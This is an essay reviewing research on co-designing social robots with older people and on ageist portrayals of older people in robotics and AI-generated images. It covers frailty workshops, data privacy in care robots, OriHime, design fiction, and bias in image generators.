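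The project started with seven areas in which a robot might help, including exercise, medicines, memory and money. The researchers dropped money after the second session because no participant wanted a social robot involved in it. Participants also wanted the robot to be a tool rather than a friend or a pet. Earlier co-design work with older people who had depression had produced a companion robot, so what people want may depend on whom researchers ask.

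The participants' stories include people who rarely appear in introductions to robotics papers. One, who had programmed computers in the days of punch cards, looked at the iPhone and decided "this is not for me". Another asked Jibo roughly a thousand trivia questions and graded the answers. Jibo did badly on Anne Frank because it gave her nationality and dates but left out the Holocaust.

A third person had trouble opening medicine bottles. They cut the shrink-wrap with a knife or razor and gripped the cap with pliers, and the day before they had gone down to the building's office to ask somebody to open one. Jibo has no hands, so it could only have reminded them to take the pill.

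In response, the researchers recommended robots dexterous enough to open bottles. A cap that is easier to open would be cheaper, but a project on designing social robots was unlikely to recommend one. The participants could remove an item from the list, but the researchers had decided on a robot before recruiting them. The researchers also chose which 29 of 229 possible stories to analyse. All the participants were white, and 26 of the 28 had a college education, so a different group might have had different complaints.

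### Starting with the day instead of the robot

The British research network Emergence began in 2022 to help get robots for older people, especially those living with frailty, out of laboratories and into use. In *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging* (2026), Potter, Hawley and colleagues blame the shortage of such robots partly on "lazy assumptions" about users. To avoid choosing the machine first, the network ran its workshops without a particular robot or task in mind.

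Clinical models treat frailty as an accumulation of deficits or a set of symptoms, so a clinician might prescribe strength exercises to a person whose grip has weakened. Asking about the person's day may show that they can't open jars of their favourite food, and have been eating less and losing weight as a result. A jar-opening robot could help, but so could better packaging or a meal delivery service.

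The network held two rounds of workshops with older people and carers in three places. For the first round, the researchers wrote ten personas, ranging from "prefrail but managing" to severely frail. A steering group that included people with experience of frailty checked them for accuracy and offensive wording. In groups of three or four, participants imagined two personas going through parts of a day, such as getting up, cooking or going out, and listed what might be difficult. They then judged how often each difficulty arose, how many people had it and how much it mattered. In the second round, the researchers asked participants for their reactions to speculative designs.

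The personas let people discuss embarrassing subjects, such as using the toilet, without talking about themselves, but they also give participants someone else to attribute needs to. The older testers in Louis Neven's study readily said that a robot would suit some other, lonelier person. A participant who says that "Dorothy" would need help with the stairs may be describing her own difficulty with stairs or her idea of frail people, and it may be impossible to tell which from the workshop notes.

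Potter and colleagues say that co-design takes time and money, that the right people aren't always available, that participants find it hard to set aside their existing beliefs about robots, and that the product may not be useful. They say that only acceptable, useful and viable robots will show whether their own exercise worked, and by that standard it is too early to judge. A network set up to promote robots also has a reason to prefer the jar-opening machine, although its members include health, care and housing providers who could pursue a different solution.

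### Participants' ageism and researchers' control

Older people may share the designers' stereotypes that co-design assumes they will correct. *Toward an intragroup approach to alleviate ageism* argues that older people can direct ageism at themselves and one another as well as suffer from it. Mannheim and Köttl (2024), in *Ageism and (Successful) Digital Engagement*, describe interviews with 15 Austrians, aged 79 on average, who had never used a computer. The interviewees attributed this to their age and described themselves as incompetent or declining, though none had a known health condition.

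The American project found a milder version of the same thing. Participants' stories included the ideas that older people can't or don't want to use technology, yet 26 of the 28 participants owned a smartphone. A designer who recorded only their opinions of older people would have mistaken a stereotype for a finding. Asking participants what they themselves did last week partly guards against this, which is one reason the stories were useful.

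Control over the agenda seems to be the more serious limit on involving older people in design. For *Ageism, Power, and Gaps*, Mannheim and colleagues interviewed 18 researchers and designers who had involved older people in making social robots. Most called this involvement important, but how much they had done varied considerably and was negotiable. Ageist views, and treating old age as a problem for technology to fix, seemed to shape what they built. They also mentioned practical constraints, including market forces and robots that are "not there yet".

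*Balancing personalization and privacy* (Mannheim, Edan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 18 interviews to look more closely at decisions about data. The interviewees named 41 types of data that their robots use, from facial expressions to sleep and family visits. Older people apparently had no part in deciding how the robots would collect or manage this data. Users had to accept all of a robot's data collection or do without the robot. One researcher recalled people who objected to some of the collection and were therefore not "a good candidate for this product".

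A product manager told the interviewers that his company had made a plastic cover for the camera when he had the robot at home. He also said that people who bring a robot with cameras into the house probably care less about privacy, an assumption he evidently applied to customers but not to himself. At another company, a group of older people at first refused to let any data leave the robot. After talking it through, they agreed on condition that they could choose which data went to whom, such as health readings to their doctor. This suggests that the design did not need to be all-or-nothing.

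These 18 people were recalling their own projects and had reasons to present them well. They also said that working with older people had made them more aware of ageism, so co-design may change the designers more than it changes the current product. In *Power Asymmetries and Co-Production Practices*, Heikkinen and Mehrabi doubt that participatory projects can ever eliminate unequal power, and ask how researchers might deal with it ethically. A practical test of participants' power would be whether they could have stopped the project or spent its money on something else, which they presumably couldn't in most robotics projects.

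### Giving the user a different role

In 2018, roboticists Hee Rin Lee and Laurel Riek proposed changing the purpose of assistive robots. According to the summary in *Personal Narratives in Technology Design*, they argued that robots designed around older people's deficits can increase ageism, because roboticists build in biases they haven't examined. They wanted to involve more older people in the design process and replace the deficit model with one of "successful" ageing.

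The proposal is a clear improvement on treating users as a list of impairments, but the word "successful" makes a person who falls ill seem to have failed. Mannheim and Köttl cite research showing that pictures of successful ageing with technology feature fairly young, active, educated and sociable people mastering new devices. Pictures of technology for the difficulties of old age tend to show a carer or a nurse using it while the older person does nothing. Neither kind of picture shows a frail person working the machine herself, which would break this pattern.

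OriHime, a Japanese robot that people can operate from bed, comes close to portraying disabled users as people who provide a service. Disabled people use it to meet others and to work. When one of them takes orders in a shop through OriHime, the customer is the person being served. The operator has colleagues and a boss, and the robot is of no use without the operator's judgment.

The strongest evidence that a role like this changes how others see someone is indirect. German workers held fewer negative beliefs about the fictional Mr M. once he used a robot and kept up, but he was there on the factory floor. A customer dealing with an OriHime might remember the robot but not the person operating it.

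Disability critics' arguments apply here as well. If a disabled employee can attend by robot, an employer has less reason to install a lift. A lift wouldn't help someone who can't leave their bed, so the objection depends on who is offered the robot and whether they had another choice. Journalists can also easily portray the operator as the inspirational figure Shew describes. And a portrayal that bases respect on paid work does little for people who can't do any, including many people with advanced dementia.

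Whether operating the robot is good work depends on things such as pay, hours, how customers behave, and whether the operator would rather be there in person. What operators say about their work would be better evidence than a description of what the robot makes possible.

### Robot priests and sushi baths

In design fiction, designers describe products that don't exist so that people can argue about them. *Hospital Beds, Robot Priests and Huggables* (Schulte, Graf and colleagues, 2020) is a mock research paper set in about 2040, when robots do most care work. It reviews 31 invented videos of care robots.

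Schulte and colleagues based their fiction on long observation in a care home, and used it to include parts of life that work on care robots usually leaves out. Their robots support recovery, dying, remembering the dead, personal growth, spiritual life (the Priestbot), and sex (XXXSilver). The researchers stress that this isn't a wish list. They want readers to ask why engineering papers usually portray a resident who has faith, grief and a sex life as someone who needs reminders.

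The idea works well because it portrays users differently without making them healthy. The people in this future are still old and in care homes, and some are dying, but they want more things. Some conventions of older portrayals remain, perhaps deliberately. Recovery and rehabilitation is still the largest category, with nine of the 31 videos, compared with three for intimacy. The invented history also keeps the familiar crisis of an ageing population, with more people over 60 than children under 5, and adds heatwaves that make lifting and washing too exhausting for human carers.

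The mock review leaves out disabled people almost entirely. It excludes 23 videos about care in other settings, such as the care of children, disabled people or people with chronic conditions. The care home residents whose lives inspired the robots don't seem to have written any of them. Schulte and colleagues suggest using the paper to start discussions in focus groups, which would be a good way to find out whether residents recognise themselves.

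The Singaporean artist Lim Wenhui, who works as Niceaunties, began her project Auntieverse in February 2023. It is a fictional world of about 1,000 AI-generated images of "aunties", a Singaporean word for older women that often implies someone conservative and bossy. The women pose on a beach in sequined bodysuits, cook on a space station and bathe wrapped in sushi. Lim wanted to show them in full control of their lives, as "the queens". She drew partly on her grandmother, who had dementia for 20 years, and imagined her escaping to a place of complete freedom.

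In *Visualizing ageing*, Chen and Wang (2026) analysed 40 of the images, interviewed Lim, and showed the project to five women in Singapore, aged from their twenties to their sixties. The younger women mostly liked the bold style, while the older ones were more critical of the stereotypical auntie. Three of the five said the aunties were too old or all looked alike, with the same silver hair and exaggerated wrinkles. "It feels like a factory, not freedom," one said. Another said the aunties she knew worked hard to survive and were "not in control like the images show".

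Chen and Wang had also taken the women in the factory pictures for workers. Lim told them that the factory is automated and the women are there to do yoga and enjoy each other's company. Her parents had worked in factories full of aunties in the 1980s, and she wanted to picture the reverse. Her intention was generous, but viewers who saw rows of identical women beside a conveyor belt didn't recognize it.

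Nobody can say exactly how much of the sameness came from the image generator. Viewers also asked why a Singaporean project looked so Japanese. This was partly because Lim likes sushi, but she also explained that an early version of Midjourney produced clear faces of Asian women only if the prompt included the word "Japanese". Later versions don't have this problem. A gallery in China couldn't show the work because it looked "too Japanese".

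Chen and Wang conclude that even unsuccessful images are valuable because they start conversations about ageing. That may be true, but it is a low standard, since a demeaning picture can start a conversation too. The five viewers they interviewed were all middle-class or wealthier, and none was over 70. The interviews are better evidence that replacing the helpless old woman with a glamorous one left some viewers feeling no better represented.

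### Correcting image generators

Rewording a prompt is an unreliable fix, as Lim's trouble with "Japanese" shows. Each word brings along whatever usually accompanied it in the training captions, so a word that improves the face may also change the clothes, the food and the room. For the Generations article that includes the uncaptioned walking frame, Andersen, Wajid and two colleagues tried prompts in age-friendly language and in the words most people would use. In most cases the generators still produced biased and unflattering pictures of older people. The team tried only a handful of prompts, though, and one asked for "a stereotypical older adult".

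Saying in the prompt what the person is doing seems to work better than choosing a politer word for their age, as it did for disabled people in INCLUDE-BENCH. "A woman of 80 repairing a radio" leaves the generator less to fill in than "an older adult". But this helps only people who already suspect a problem when they write the prompt, and others still get the default portrayal.

Developers could change the default by retraining an image generator on more varied pictures. Andersen and Wajid recommend this, and also recommend involving people of different ages in choosing the data. In a review of ageism and AI, Amundsen (2025) finds that older people are under-represented in datasets and that designers have no age-inclusive standards to follow. Image quality is also an issue. Chen and Wang cite research in which generators made pictures of older people darker and less sharp than pictures of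 younger people.

Captions may matter as much as the pictures. If a photograph's caption mentions the walking frame in it, an image generator can learn to treat the frame as separate from old age and draw one only when asked. Rewriting captions would therefore address the cause more directly than adding cheerful photographs with the same vague descriptions. Andersen and Wajid's advice on training data is also plausible, but they don't report a test of it.

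Developers would also have to decide what a corrected image generator should produce. Suppose that one older person in five uses a walking aid, and a generator matches that rate. An editor who asks for four pictures for an article will still see no walking aid in any of them about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and each reader will see only one picture. Four pictures are also too few to show whether the generator is accurate, which takes hundreds to check.

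People need to look at the pictures themselves, because automatic labels can be wrong and counting walking aids doesn't show whether a picture is demeaning. Family carers and professionals noticed that the personas with Down syndrome were relentlessly cheerful, and older and disabled evaluators would probably notice other things. They won't all agree, as the reactions to Auntieverse show, and older evaluators may have absorbed some ageism themselves, so there is reason to recruit many evaluators and report their disagreements instead of averaging their judgments.

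### Too wrinkled and too smooth

Showing older people making decisions or operating the robot would do more to correct a picture than making everyone look happy, which is the simplest change. If an older woman beams while a robot hands her a glass of water, for example, she is still only receiving something. Smiles do very little for older people because survey respondents already rate them as warm, and a smile adds to that warmth without showing whether they are competent.

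Cheerful pictures can also be as uniform as sad ones, as DALL-E 3's pictures of disabled people were, and they leave out anybody who is in pain, tired or bored. In generated stories, praising an older character for achieving something "despite her age" has a similar effect. People who don't match these portrayals may then seem to be failing their group.

Older viewers may not believe the cheerful pictures. Sharma and Fatima (2026), in *Perfect faces, imperfect fit*, interviewed Australians aged 65 and over about advertisements made with AI, which companies and public services use in areas such as aged care and health insurance. Most disliked the faces, calling them "too perfect to trust" and "plastic, like someone ironed out their face". One wanted to see real people in advertisements about care or pensions and wouldn't trust the message otherwise. These Australians missed the wrinkles that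 generators had smoothed away, whereas viewers in Singapore had complained that wrinkles were exaggerated.

Not everyone objected to AI itself. One person said they would believe a friendly, honest-looking face "even if it's AI-generated". Sharma and Fatima don't say how many people they interviewed, and they don't compare them with younger viewers, who might dislike plastic faces just as much. The participants also knew that AI had made the advertisements, so some may have been reacting to that rather than to the faces. Showing people real and generated portraits without saying which were which would separate the two reactions.

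Sharma and Fatima recommend that publicly funded campaigns normally use real people who look their age, and that agencies test AI-generated pictures with older people before using them. They also want AI-made faces to be labelled. Labels are fair to viewers, but if people distrust a face because they know it is artificial, a label would lower trust in even a good picture. An editor illustrating an article about a care robot could avoid the problem by photographing someone who uses one and asking them how they would like to appear.
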